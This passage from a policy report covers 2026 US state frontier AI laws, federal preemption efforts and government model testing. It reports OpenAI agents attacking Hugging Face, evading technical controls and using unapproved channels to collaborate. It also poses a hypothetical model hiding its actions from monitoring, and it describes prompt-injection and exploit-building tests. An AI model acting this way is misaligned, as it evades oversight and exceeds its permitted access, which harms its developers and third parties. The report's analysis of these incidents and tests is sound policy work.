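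New York also has a specialized regulator, the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), within the Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers. DIGIT can write rules to carry out the act and can consider adding reporting and publication requirements, so New York could demand more from developers without a new vote in the legislature. In California, OES can issue regulations only to recognize equivalent federal rules on incident reporting.

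Large developers must file a disclosure statement with DIGIT naming their owners and contacts, renew it at least every two years, and pay a share of the office's costs. Without a current statement, they may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state. DIGIT has no express power to refuse a statement because a model is unsafe, even though the requirement resembles a license. The specific penalty for failing to file is $1,000 a day. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* reported that New York opened its registration portal in November 2026 and that large developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, have until January 1 to register. A state spokesperson declined to detail how the state would act against a company that failed to register.

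New York caps fines for other violations at $1 million for a first violation, the same as California, and $3 million for each later one. As in California, these fines apply only to large developers. New York also has more control over the summaries of internal-use risk, because DIGIT must agree to any schedule other than a quarterly one. According to the National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*, the Department of Financial Services wants each summary within 30 days of the end of the quarter.

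When Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act, Assemblymember Alex Bores said New York had "the strongest AI transparency law in the country", according to her office's *Setting a Standard for AI Transparency and Safety*. His claim was defensible on deadlines, rulemaking and repeat fines. But the act has no whistleblower section of its own, which is a serious omission in a law that depends on knowing what happens inside companies.

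New York is still building the staff to do this work. DIGIT's first full-time hire was Marc Gilman, whom Hochul appointed deputy director for the RAISE Act in September 2026, according to WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines*. Department of Financial Services staff were already working on the act. A new center at Binghamton University, funded with $55 million in donations and capital, will help DIGIT review the frameworks companies submit and will evaluate advanced AI systems independently. The state attorney general announced a separate AI enforcement unit on November 17.

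Hochul may also ask for a wider law. Infobae's *Multas de hasta USD 3 millones y reportes en 72 horas* (2026) reported that her administration was considering "kill switches", which could isolate or shut down an advanced model acting out of control. A kill-switch rule would require a specific safeguard, which the RAISE Act does not currently do.

### Illinois adds an outside audit

Illinois became the third state with a transparency law for frontier developers when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on July 6, 2026, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The Daily Herald reported that Pritzker said Congress and the president should be passing similar legislation but had been unwilling to. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three states have effectively set a national standard, because developers of advanced models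 will operate in those states as well as elsewhere in the country.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* combines California's whistleblower protections with New York's 72-hour deadline, disclosure statement and higher fines for repeat violations. Unlike either state's law, it also requires every large developer, from January 1, 2028, to hire an independent auditor once a year to check whether the developer has complied with the act's rules on frameworks, transparency reports, internal-use summaries and truthful statements.

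The auditor must have experience with technical experts in frontier model safety. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other. The developer pays for the audit, but the payment cannot depend on the result. The auditor gets access to the unredacted versions of published documents and to other materials reasonably necessary for the audit, although the developer can require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises and take no copies. The report must identify any material departures from the rules and assess the developer's internal controls, including whether senior staff have the authority to carry out the framework. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it.

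The audit gives outsiders a way to learn about a broken promise without waiting for an employee to come forward. But the auditor mainly checks whether the company did what it said it would do, so a developer with lax thresholds could pass if it applied them faithfully. Anthropic's voluntary outside review has the same limit.

The audit will also not happen for some time. Even Illinois's framework requirement does not begin until 2028, so in 2027 the state will rely mainly on disclosure statements, incident reports and whistleblowers.

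California has also taken up outside checks, in two bills of September 2026, SB 813 and AB 1405. As introduced in 2025, SB 813 would have let state-designated private bodies certify AI developers who volunteered, and AB 1405 would have required AI auditors to enroll with the state.

### A Monday morning incident

Suppose a frontier developer had $600 million in revenue in 2026 and runs its model in all three states. At 9 a.m. on Monday, March 1, 2027, its staff discover that a model in internal use has been disguising its actions to evade the company's monitoring. The behavior occurred outside a test of deception and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe, but nobody is in immediate danger.

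| State | Who must receive the report | Deadline | Maximum fine for a first missed report |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York | DIGIT | Thursday, March 4, 9 a.m. | $1 million |
| Illinois | Emergency management agency and attorney general | Thursday, March 4, 9 a.m. | $1 million |
| California | Office of Emergency Services | Tuesday, March 16 | $1 million |

The report can be short. It gives the date of the event, explains why it qualifies as a critical safety incident, and describes it in plain terms. The reporting forms in all three states must also include a place to say whether the incident involved internal use. Because the company can send corrections later, it has little excuse for waiting until it fully understands the event.

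All three laws would require the company to alert an appropriate authority by 9 a.m. on Tuesday if the model's behavior also put someone at imminent risk of death or serious injury. None states that this alert replaces the ordinary report, so a careful company would send both.

The hardest part may be working out when the reporting period began. Illinois counts from when the company learns enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. If staff already had the decisive logs at 9 a.m. on the previous Friday, the 72 hours would run out at 9 a.m. on Monday, just as management realized what had happened. New York could argue the same, because learning those facts is one of the two events that start its reporting period. California counts from discovery and leaves enough time for an internal investigation before reporting.

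The company could face up to $3 million in fines for missing all three deadlines if it had no earlier violations. For a repeat offender, the maximum would be $7 million, because New York and Illinois could each seek $3 million. If its revenue were $400 million instead of $600 million, the company would still have to send the same reports but would face no fine under any of the three laws for failing to send them.

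### The first year under SB 53

Only California's law, SB 53, was in force in 2026, and there is little public information about its first year. OpenAI and Anthropic published documents to comply with it, but there is no public count of how many developers have done so or how many incidents they have reported. Individual incident reports are confidential, and the annual summaries required from California's Office of Emergency Services (OES) do not begin until January 1, 2027. There are no publicly known fines under SB 53 or court rulings that a developer violated it.

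SB 53's definitions did not cover the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both SB 53 and SB 1047, called that gap a mistake, according to Pho (2026) in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*.

The text of the act helps explain why. Two of the four kinds of critical safety incident require death or injury. A third, harm from a catastrophic risk, would have required more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 people dead or seriously hurt. The fourth is deception. OpenAI has acknowledged that its agents worked around technical controls and used unapproved channels to collaborate, which comes close. But the state would have to show that the agents deceived OpenAI itself and that this demonstrated a materially higher catastrophic risk. It would also have to address the exception for tests, though this covers only tests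 designed to provoke deception.

In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen the law. It proposed requiring developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that could get past another organization's security and compromise its confidential information, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. The Hugging Face attack closely fits that description. OpenAI was already expanding its own monitoring, so the law would have required little extra from it and would have bound its competitors too. The proposal is still evidence that the developer involved saw a gap in the law.

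California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, began investigating the attack without waiting for an amendment. He announced the formal investigation in September and served a subpoena on OpenAI around the start of October, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). The subpoena was part of a broader inquiry into cybersecurity incidents and risks at the company.

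On November 16 Bonta sued. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reported his claim that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI had tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. Bonta alleges that OpenAI created a public nuisance and broke a law against unfair or fraudulent business practices. A state could bring either claim against a company in almost any industry. SB 53 does not bar such claims, because it provides that its duties add to those under other laws and do not limit existing remedies.

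The lawsuit may influence developers more than SB 53 has so far, because it concerns how OpenAI ran its tests, whereas SB 53 mostly concerns what a company publishes and reports. But no court has yet ruled on the allegations. A general law also gives developers less warning of what they must do, since a court decides after the event whether their precautions were good enough.

*Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (Ziosi et al., 2026), argues that California's choices in carrying out SB 53 affect AI governance across the United States and around the world. By January 1, 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the act's definitions of a frontier model and of the developers it covers. The department's mandate for this review does not include the definition of a critical safety incident, so the legislature would have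 to close the gap that the Hugging Face attack exposed.

### Disclosure without a required level of safety

Critics object that a developer can obey these laws and still release a dangerous model. None of the three states sets a maximum level of risk, requires a particular safeguard or gives an official the power to stop a release. A company could set its thresholds so high that no model would reach them, publish them, and comply. Winshell (2025) reported in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* that lobbying by the tech industry had weakened SB 53 and that the final law traded away provisions on safety and liability. The California legislature conceded part of the critics' point in the act, writing that "collective safety will depend in part on frontier developers taking due care".

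Supporters can reply that the laws make a company's own promises enforceable. Before 2026, a developer that ignored its safety framework mainly risked its reputation. Now California can fine a large developer for breaking the framework it published under SB 53, even if nobody was hurt. The ban on false statements also makes it risky for a company to promise more than it does. Legislatures also do not have to write technical standards, which may be out of date within a year because the field changes quickly.

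The reply works only as long as companies keep making strict promises. A legal duty to follow its own framework gives a company's lawyers a reason to make the framework vague. A developer can also remove an inconvenient promise if it publishes a justification, and it can put its boldest promises only in separate voluntary policies.

Publication does put some pressure on developers to set stricter standards, because customers, journalists and legislators can compare frameworks, and a company whose thresholds are far laxer than its rivals' has to defend them. New York may be able to add to this pressure, since the Binghamton center will review frameworks with DIGIT. But the objection is right about the current laws, which can expose a low standard but do not forbid it.

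Even so, SB 53 restored a legal duty that ended when Trump rescinded Order 14110. Developers of the most capable models must again tell a government about the risks they find, and they must now also publish some of the results. SB 53 counts as kept because it still has its original name, scope and powers, and it has more legal force than any developer's voluntary promise.

Enforcement is less certain, because the attorney general can fine a company for ignoring its framework only after finding out that it did. Until the Illinois audits begin in 2028, that will usually depend on an employee speaking up, an incident too large to hide, or an admission by the company.

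## Attempts to override the state laws

California, New York and Illinois can enforce their frontier laws only as long as federal law allows it. Since 2025, members of Congress, the White House and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) have all tried to restrict what states can enforce. By early December 2026 none had overridden a state frontier law, but they had put pressure on states considering new ones.

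### Why an executive order is not enough

The US Constitution makes federal law supreme where it conflicts with state law, and the displacement of a state law is called preemption. Congress can preempt state law expressly by writing in a statute that states may not regulate a subject. Courts can also find that a federal statute preempts state law by implication when nobody could obey both laws, when the state law obstructs Congress's goals, or when Congress has regulated a subject so fully that it left nothing to the states. A federal agency can preempt state law with a binding rule, but only within the powers Congress has given it.

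An executive order cannot preempt a state law because it binds only federal agencies. According to *Inside the DOJ's New AI Litigation Task Force*, by the law firm Baker Botts, the Commerce Department would first have to refer the state law to the Justice Department, the Justice Department would have to sue, and a judge would have to block the law. Until then, companies have to obey it.

### The ten-year moratorium

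The first attempt took the strongest route, an act of Congress. The original version of the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, the 2025 tax and spending law, would have barred states for ten years from enforcing "any law or regulation regulating artificial intelligence models" (Hung, 2026). State lawmakers, attorneys general, consumer advocates and some Republicans opposed the clause, according to eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance*. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it on July 1, 2025, and the act became law without it three days later.

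SB 53 was still a bill at the time. If the moratorium had passed, Governor Newsom could still have signed the bill that September, but California could not have enforced it until July 2035. The same restriction would have applied to New York and Illinois. Trump had already ended the federal reporting duty, and the moratorium would have kept states from enforcing their own.

### Executive Order 14365

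Trump turned to his executive powers on December 11, 2025, when he signed Executive Order 14365, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2025). In the order, he called for a "minimally burdensome" national standard and told agencies to act against state laws until Congress passed one.

The order gave the attorney general 30 days to create a task force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws in court. The Commerce Department had until March 11, 2026 to publish a list of "onerous" state laws. States with laws on the list would lose their "non-deployment" funds from the Broadband Equity Access and Deployment Program, as far as federal law allows. These are federal broadband funds for purposes other than building networks. Trump also told agencies to consider withholding other grants from states unless they agreed not to enforce their AI laws while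 receiving the money.

A funding condition leaves a state law in force but makes it expensive to keep. California would lose broadband money over SB 53 only if Commerce put the law on the list. The order names only one state law, a Colorado act against algorithmic discrimination (unfair treatment of protected groups by AI systems).

Two other instructions are more relevant to SB 53. Commerce had to identify laws that may force developers to disclose information in violation of the First Amendment, which limits what the government can compel people to say. After Commerce published its list, the Federal Communications Commission was supposed to consider a national disclosure standard for AI models that would preempt conflicting state laws. The commission would first have to show that Congress gave it power over AI models, which is doubtful because its main job is regulating communications.

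The attorney general created the task force on January 9, 2026, in the Justice Department's *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force* (2026). On April 24 the department joined a lawsuit against Colorado brought by Elon Musk's company xAI. PPC Land's *U.S. joins xAI's fight against Colorado's AI bias law* (2026) reported that the federal government had never before directly joined a case against a state AI law. According to Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado's Algorithmic Discrimination Law* (2026), the department argued that Colorado's act itself compelled discrimination and so violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection.

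Colorado Governor Jared Polis signed a narrower replacement for the state's law on May 14, before any court ruled. The lawsuit may have hastened the change, but Polis had expressed reservations about the original act when he signed it in 2024, according to the National Law Review's *U.S. AI Law* (2026).

The Colorado case is a poor model for a challenge to SB 53, because SB 53 does not regulate discrimination. A challenger would more likely argue that it compels speech or burdens interstate commerce. In December 2025, xAI sued over a different California disclosure law, which requires developers to reveal their training data, and called it a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", according to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). That argument would be harder to make against SB 53, which lets developers redact trade secrets from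 what they publish.

No court appears to have ruled against a frontier transparency law, and the task force is not publicly known to have sued over SB 53, New York's RAISE Act or Illinois's SB 315. The New York and Illinois laws may have gone unchallenged because they were not yet in force, but SB 53 had been in force for eleven months.

The administration's clearest success against frontier regulation came from a letter opposing Utah's House Bill 286. The bill, written by Republican state representative Doug Fiefia, would have required large frontier developers to publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days. On February 12, 2026, the White House wrote to the majority leader of the Utah Senate, calling it an "unfixable bill", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The bill had cleared a House committee without dissent, but it died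 in the Senate. The letter had no legal force, but the timing suggests that it mattered. In June Fiefia unseated a state senator, and he plans to bring the bill back.

### The White House framework and the FTC statement

On March 20, 2026, the White House sent Congress a legislative framework that again sought a "minimally burdensome national standard". Order 14365 had called for the framework and exempted some state laws from preemption, including those on child safety, data centers and a state's own use of AI. The order did not exempt frontier safety laws. The framework was only a request to Congress, so SB 53 remained in force.

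The FTC's proposal of July 1 relied on the existing ban on deceptive business practices in Section 5 of the FTC Act. The commission voted 2 to 0 to ask for comments on a policy statement under which a company that secretly steers its AI system's answers toward an ideological goal may be deceiving consumers. In its announcement, the FTC (2026) gave Colorado's act as an example of a state law that appears to force companies to do this. It argued that federal law implicitly overrides such a law wherever the two conflict.

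Colorado had replaced that act seven weeks earlier. Steptoe's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy Under State AI Laws* noted that the proposal was also almost four months late and was nonbinding guidance. In a joint comment, the digital rights group EFF (2026) argued that the FTC cannot preempt state laws that Congress has not displaced. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC, 2026) made the same objection and said the FTC had failed to show how obeying a state law could be deceptive.

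Even if the FTC's theory were right, it would hardly affect SB 53, which requires developers to publish and report information about risk, not to change a model's answers. The FTC's statement was still a proposal in late November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

### The FRONTIER Act and its three versions

The most serious threat to SB 53 comes from a bill that would also create federal safety duties. On June 4, 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a draft called the Great American AI Act. For three years, it would have barred state laws "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model, which would have suspended SB 53 for at least that long. Trahan's office said in a document that the California, New York and Illinois frontier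 laws would be "federalized" and that state attorneys general could still enforce the federal standards, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

*Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock 2026) called the draft the best federal framework for frontier safety yet proposed, but judged that its sweeping preemption would make it do more harm than good. Trahan and Obernolte narrowed the preemption clause over the next seven weeks and introduced the revised bill on July 23 as the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925. Bullock then called it by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced, though he still saw flaws, according to a release on Capitol Releases.

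Section 9(b) of the House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would stop states from adopting or enforcing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas:

- disclosure of how a developer assesses and manages catastrophic risk
- audits and other outside checks of that work
- reports to the government about safety incidents.

Under the July bill, states could still apply general laws that do not target AI developers, regulate how people and businesses use AI, protect minors, and set rules for their own purchases. California's public nuisance suit against OpenAI is based on general law, so the bill would probably not block such claims. The bill covers fewer subjects than the June draft but has no expiry date.

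The ban covers enforcing laws as well as adopting them, and the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office lists SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as examples of the laws it targets. The word "new" leaves some doubt about whether the ban applies to SB 53, because California could argue that the law's duties are older than the federal act.

If courts agreed with the sponsors, SB 53 would lose its requirements to publish frameworks and transparency reports, to submit summaries of risk from internal use to the state, and to report critical safety incidents. Its whistleblower protections would probably survive, because they fall outside the three areas. It is less clear whether the duty to follow a published framework would survive. Section 9 covers the disclosure of a developer's practices, not the practices themselves, but California could no longer require a framework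 for the company to follow.

Federal duties would replace much of what California would lose, and the state's attorney general could opt in to enforce them. But large developers would have a year after enactment to publish a federal framework, while Section 9 has no delayed start. Read literally, Section 9 would end California's framework requirement up to a year before the federal one began.

Section 9 also protects more companies than the bill regulates. Its definition of an AI developer includes any entity that builds or owns an AI model, even if the model is far below the bill's threshold of 10^26 training operations. A state therefore could not require incident reports from a smaller developer, even though the federal reporting duty would not apply to it.

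On November 19 Trahan released an outline that would turn the clause into floor preemption, meaning the federal act would override weaker state laws but leave more protective ones in force. Lau and colleagues cited a Politico report that she might advance the new version without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes.

A federal floor would not preserve every part of SB 53. The July bill treats any loss of control of a frontier model as a critical safety incident, whereas SB 53 counts it only if it causes death or injury. If Trahan keeps the July definition, it would probably override California's, which is weaker. But under a floor, California could later pass a stricter rule, which the July text would forbid.

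The outline does not specify who would compare the laws or how. A state law that required incident reports sooner than the federal act but from fewer developers would be stricter in one respect and weaker in another, and a court might have to decide whether to compare the laws provision by provision or as a whole. Trahan had not released the full text by late November.

### One national rulebook

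The industry's main argument is that companies operating nationwide need one set of rules. Trevor Wagener, chief economist of the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade group, estimated in November 2025 that preempting state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. He attributes about $561 billion of that to extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

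More than nine-tenths of the estimate therefore depends on CCIA's own assumptions about how much state laws slow adoption and how much adoption raises productivity. The estimate also concerns state AI laws in general, of which CCIA counted 131 enacted in 2025. Only a handful of state laws deal with frontier safety, and they govern the companies that train the most capable models, not the businesses that decide whether to use them. The $600 billion figure is thus weak evidence for displacing SB 53.

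CCIA's president, Matt Schruers, made a more concrete case at a panel on December 1, pointing to online safety laws that require companies to verify users' ages while restricting the data they can collect to do so. He said inconsistent rules could drive smaller businesses out of some states. Keith (2026) reported in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* that Schruers sees preemption as a means to a harmonized national approach, not an end in itself.

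This complaint applies less to the frontier laws. The three laws largely match, and only large developers can be fined under them. Meeting different deadlines and submitting separate filings costs money, but these companies can afford it. The industry's case would be stronger if more states passed frontier laws that required incompatible safeguards.

EPIC's director, Alan Butler, accepts that a federal law could bring consistency. At the same panel, he argued that Congress should match the strongest state protections and leave courts to resolve direct conflicts under the ordinary rules of preemption, an approach close to floor preemption.

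State legislators object mainly to losing the power to respond to new dangers. In June, 203 of them from 42 states signed a letter against the three-year freeze in the Great American AI Act, warning that the technology industry would use the freeze to get state measures struck down in court. Fiefia, who signed the letter, told the panel that "three years is a lifetime in AI". Yet he also said that the federal government should handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines. SB 53 and his own Utah bill address those risks, so his objection applies more strongly to a weak or slow federal law than to federal law in general.

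Neither Fiefia nor Butler expected a comprehensive federal law within a year. H.R. 9925 will expire when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, and its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

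## Government testing of models

The Commerce Department already tests some frontier models before release, while Congress and the states dispute who may regulate the developers. Its testing center began as the US AI Safety Institute, later became CAISI, and in autumn 2026 became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). "Super Intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for AI. The center remains a small office inside NIST and has always depended on developers' consent to test their models.

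### From the agreement to the feedback

An evaluation before release starts with a voluntary agreement. OpenAI and Anthropic signed theirs in August 2024. On May 5, 2026, the center announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, but not Meta. MeriTalk reported that the center had also renegotiated the two older agreements to reflect the administration's priorities.

The developer then gives the center access to the model, often in a form that the public never gets. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* says that developers frequently supply models with "reduced or removed" safeguards. Testers need this because they can't tell from a refusal what the model could do for someone who got around its safeguards.

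The results for unreleased models are mostly confidential, but a public report gives a good idea of the methods. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) compares a Chinese model with three American ones: Anthropic's Mythos Preview and Opus 4.8, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. To measure what the American models could do, the center tested them without their system-level safeguards, such as separate filters that block dangerous requests. It left in place the model-level safeguards, the tendency to refuse that models learn in training, so the scores may understate what a model with no safeguards could do.

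One of the cyber tests was ExploitBench, on which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra later got a perfect score. The test uses 41 known flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. For each flaw, the model gets a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that repairs it, and has up to 300 messages to build the most powerful attack it can. It earns credit for up to 16 achievements, from crashing the engine to running code of the attacker's choice. Mythos Preview earned 57.2 percent of the available credit, GPT-5.5 40.7 percent and Opus 4.8 38.1 percent. But GPT-5.5 beat Mythos Preview by 70.5 percent to 65.6 percent on a set of difficult hacking puzzles, so which of the two ranked higher depended on the test.

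The center also tests whether outsiders can make a model act against its user. It has the model work in a simulated office, hides malicious instructions in emails, calendar events and documents, and records whether the model follows them. The center leaves the safeguards on for this test because it wants to measure how well the product protects an ordinary customer.

The safeguards also stay on for the biology test in the GLM-5.2 report. The center asks a private set of sensitive questions and measures how often the model answers and in how much detail. It does not grade accuracy, so a detailed but useless answer counts the same as a dangerous one, and the test does not show how much the model would help someone make a weapon. The report has no test of help with chemical weapons, although its general science questions include chemistry. Any tests the center runs on unreleased models for chemical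 dangers are not public.

The center is a small standards office with few weapons specialists, so it draws on other agencies through the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*, the founding members in November 2024 included the Defense Department and its National Security Agency (NSA), the Energy Department and ten of its national laboratories, the Department of Homeland Security, and the National Institutes of Health. Experts from more than ten agencies now take part in the taskforce, through which they can join evaluations and give feedback. The agreements allow testing in classified settings.

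After testing, the evaluators share their findings with the developer. NIST describes the purpose as "voluntary product improvements", and the developer decides which ones to make. The developer can release the model unchanged, because the center cannot require a fix or a delay.

### What the 2025 renaming changed

When Secretary Lutnick renamed the institute in June 2025, he said that people had long used "censorship and regulations" under the guise of national security and that "innovators will no longer be limited by these standards". The institute had never had the power to impose standards. Carvao (2025), writing the day after Lutnick's statement, found it somewhat contradictory because he also promised that AI systems would remain secure by the government's national security standards.

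The center's assigned tasks are a better guide than the speech. The table compares the six tasks in the Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* with the institute's original work. The earlier tasks come from the Commerce Department's 2023 founding announcement, Akin Gump's *Department of Commerce to Launch US Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2023), and Digital Policy Alert's *Adopted Strategic Vision for Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute (AISI)*, which summarizes the institute's 2024 strategy.

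| Subject | Institute, 2023–2024 | Center, June 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing models | Test advanced models for new risks | Test for national security risks, with a focus on "demonstrable" ones | Kept, with a narrower aim |
| Guidelines and standards | Cover safety, security and testing | Cover security; help industry write voluntary standards | Kept, without "safety" |
| AI-generated content | Develop standards for authenticating it | Not mentioned | Dropped |
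| Discrimination and privacy | Develop ways to reduce algorithmic discrimination and protect privacy | Not mentioned | Dropped |
| Foreign models | Not among the founding tasks | Compare them with American models; look for backdoors and foreign influence | Added |
| Other countries | Work with allies' safety institutes | Oppose "burdensome" foreign rules; seek US dominance of standards | Largely reversed |

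The deepest cuts were to work on how AI treats individuals. ANSI's *Commerce Department Releases Strategic Vision on AI Safety* (2024) described the old institute's scope as covering national security, public safety and individual rights. The 2025 statement kept national security, giving cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons as examples. Most frontier safety measures address these same dangers, so the renaming took less away from work on catastrophic risk than Lutnick's rhetoric implied.

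The statement does not mention loss of control, so it is unclear whether the center will test for it. The words "such as" before the statement's three examples allow the center to do so but do not require it. In 2025 an official could have argued that a model acting against its developer's wishes was not yet a "demonstrable" risk, but that argument became much harder to make after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026.

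The autumn 2026 renaming of NIST's center to the *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* changed almost nothing besides the name. The mandate on its page lists the same six tasks as the 2025 text, with "SI" in place of "AI". The center counts as narrowed overall because of what it lost in 2025, even though it gained the work on foreign models.

### The evaluation of DeepSeek V4

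CAISI's most detailed public reports are about foreign models. One, published on May 1, 2026, covers DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model. The model has open weights, so anyone can download and run it, and CAISI needed no agreement with DeepSeek to test it. CAISI ran the model on rented cloud hardware and reproduced one of DeepSeek's published results to check its setup.

The evaluation covered five fields: cyber, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. CAISI committed to the overall set of tests in advance, so it could not pick the ones that made the Chinese model look bad. Two of the nine tests used non-public problems, so the answers are unlikely to have been in the models' training data.

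| Test | Task | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Hacking puzzles | 71% | 46% | 32% (estimated from a sample) |
| PortBench (not public) | Rewriting a program in another language | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (not public) | Abstract puzzles | 79% | 63% | 46% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Repairing real software | 81% | 79% | 74% |
| GPQA-Diamond | Graduate-level science questions | 96% | 91% | 90% |
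| SMT 2025 | High school competition mathematics | 99% | 94% | 96% |
| Overall score | All nine tests | 1,260 | 999 | 800 |

The center calculated the overall score with a method from school examinations, treating models as students. The method jointly estimates each model's ability, θ, and each task's difficulty, δ. The chance that a model solves a task is 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ)), which is one half when ability equals difficulty and approaches one as ability increases beyond that.

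The center then converts ability into points, where a 400-point lead means ten times the odds of success. GPT-5.5 led DeepSeek V4 by 460 points, or about 14 times the odds. On a task that DeepSeek V4 would solve half the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93 percent of the time.

CAISI concluded that DeepSeek V4 was about eight months behind the American frontier and performed much like GPT-5. DeepSeek had reported results level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were only two months old. DeepSeek V4 was cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini, the American model closest to it in ability and cost, on five of the seven tests that allowed a comparison. Its cost ranged from 53 percent below that model's to 41 percent above.

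The eight-month figure depends a good deal on the choice of tests. DeepSeek V4 slightly outscored Opus 4.6 on all three mathematics tests and came close to it on general science. Most of its deficit came from hacking, PortBench and the abstract puzzles. Each of the five fields had equal weight, so the abstract puzzles counted for as much as the three mathematics tests together. This weighting is defensible because nearly every model scored close to perfect in mathematics. But CAISI built PortBench and keeps it secret, so outsiders cannot check one of the results that contributed most to DeepSeek's deficit.

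The DeepSeek report measured ability and cost, which makes it more useful for judging the race with China than for judging danger. The GLM-5.2 assessment, which the center released on July 17, is useful for both. It found that Z.ai's model matched the overall ability of GPT-5.2, released six months earlier, and the hacking ability of Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. The model refused most openly malicious cyber requests, but it refused none of the ten tasks that involved building a working attack without any stated bad intent. It also answered more of the sensitive biology questions than the American models. Because anyone can remove the safeguards from an open-weight model, these results show the minimum that a determined person could get out of it.

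### Growth and disruption in 2026

By its first anniversary, the old institute had completed pre-deployment testing of one new model, according to the Commerce Department. By May 2026, the center had done more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because the larger may include tests of models already on the market. Even so, the center was testing far more than before, under an administration that many had expected to turn it toward speeding up AI. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) noted that the testing had continued throughout.

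The center's leadership was much less stable. In April 2026 the White House forced out its new director, Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, after four days. Some officials attributed this to the administration's feud with Anthropic. Reports differ on whether he left the center entirely. The Associated Press wrote that he had been fired, while Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, withdrew an earlier claim that he would leave altogether.

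Commerce replaced him with Chris Fall, who had worked at the Energy Department during Trump's first term. Fall resigned in July after three months, and Financial Express' *Who is Arvind Raman?* reported that the department gave no reason. Arvind Raman took over as acting head while remaining director of NIST. The center still had no permanent director in November.

In June the White House also restricted what the center could publish. National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross and other officials told it to stop issuing public assessments while agencies carried out Executive Order 14409, according to *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal article reprinted by Hindustan Times. They had already made the center take down its announcement of the three new agreements. Testing continued inside the government. Some officials complained that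 the order, which assigned a classified cyber benchmark to security agencies, directed a new group to do what the center was already doing.

Senator Ted Budd of North Carolina, a Republican like the president, objected within weeks. In *CAISI Letter*, Budd (2026) asked the White House to let the center publish "to the extent possible". He argued that its findings help outside researchers and that its reports on DeepSeek help American businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models. He was using competitiveness to argue for keeping a safety measure.

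The center published its GLM-5.2 assessment three weeks after Budd's letter, so the halt was not total, but regular reports do not seem to have followed. In November, the Associated Press still described the center as having stopped publishing, and on November 24 the center's home page still featured the GLM-5.2 assessment as news.

Some results could reasonably be kept secret. A would-be attacker could learn from the GLM-5.2 report, for example, that a free model will build exploits without refusing. That risk could justify leaving out certain details or delaying a report until a developer has fixed a problem. It does not justify withholding overall scores or a general account of how well the safeguards work, because the public needs these to compare a developer's claims with an outside assessment.

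The center also lacked influence over the most important decision of the summer. In June the Commerce Department restricted access to Anthropic's most capable models, showing that the government was willing to keep a model off the market. The center appears to have tested one of the models only days earlier, and Fall reportedly received a briefing on what it could do. But according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, those evaluations seem to have had little effect on the decision, which came out of a struggle among presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders.

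### Money and staff beside the British institute

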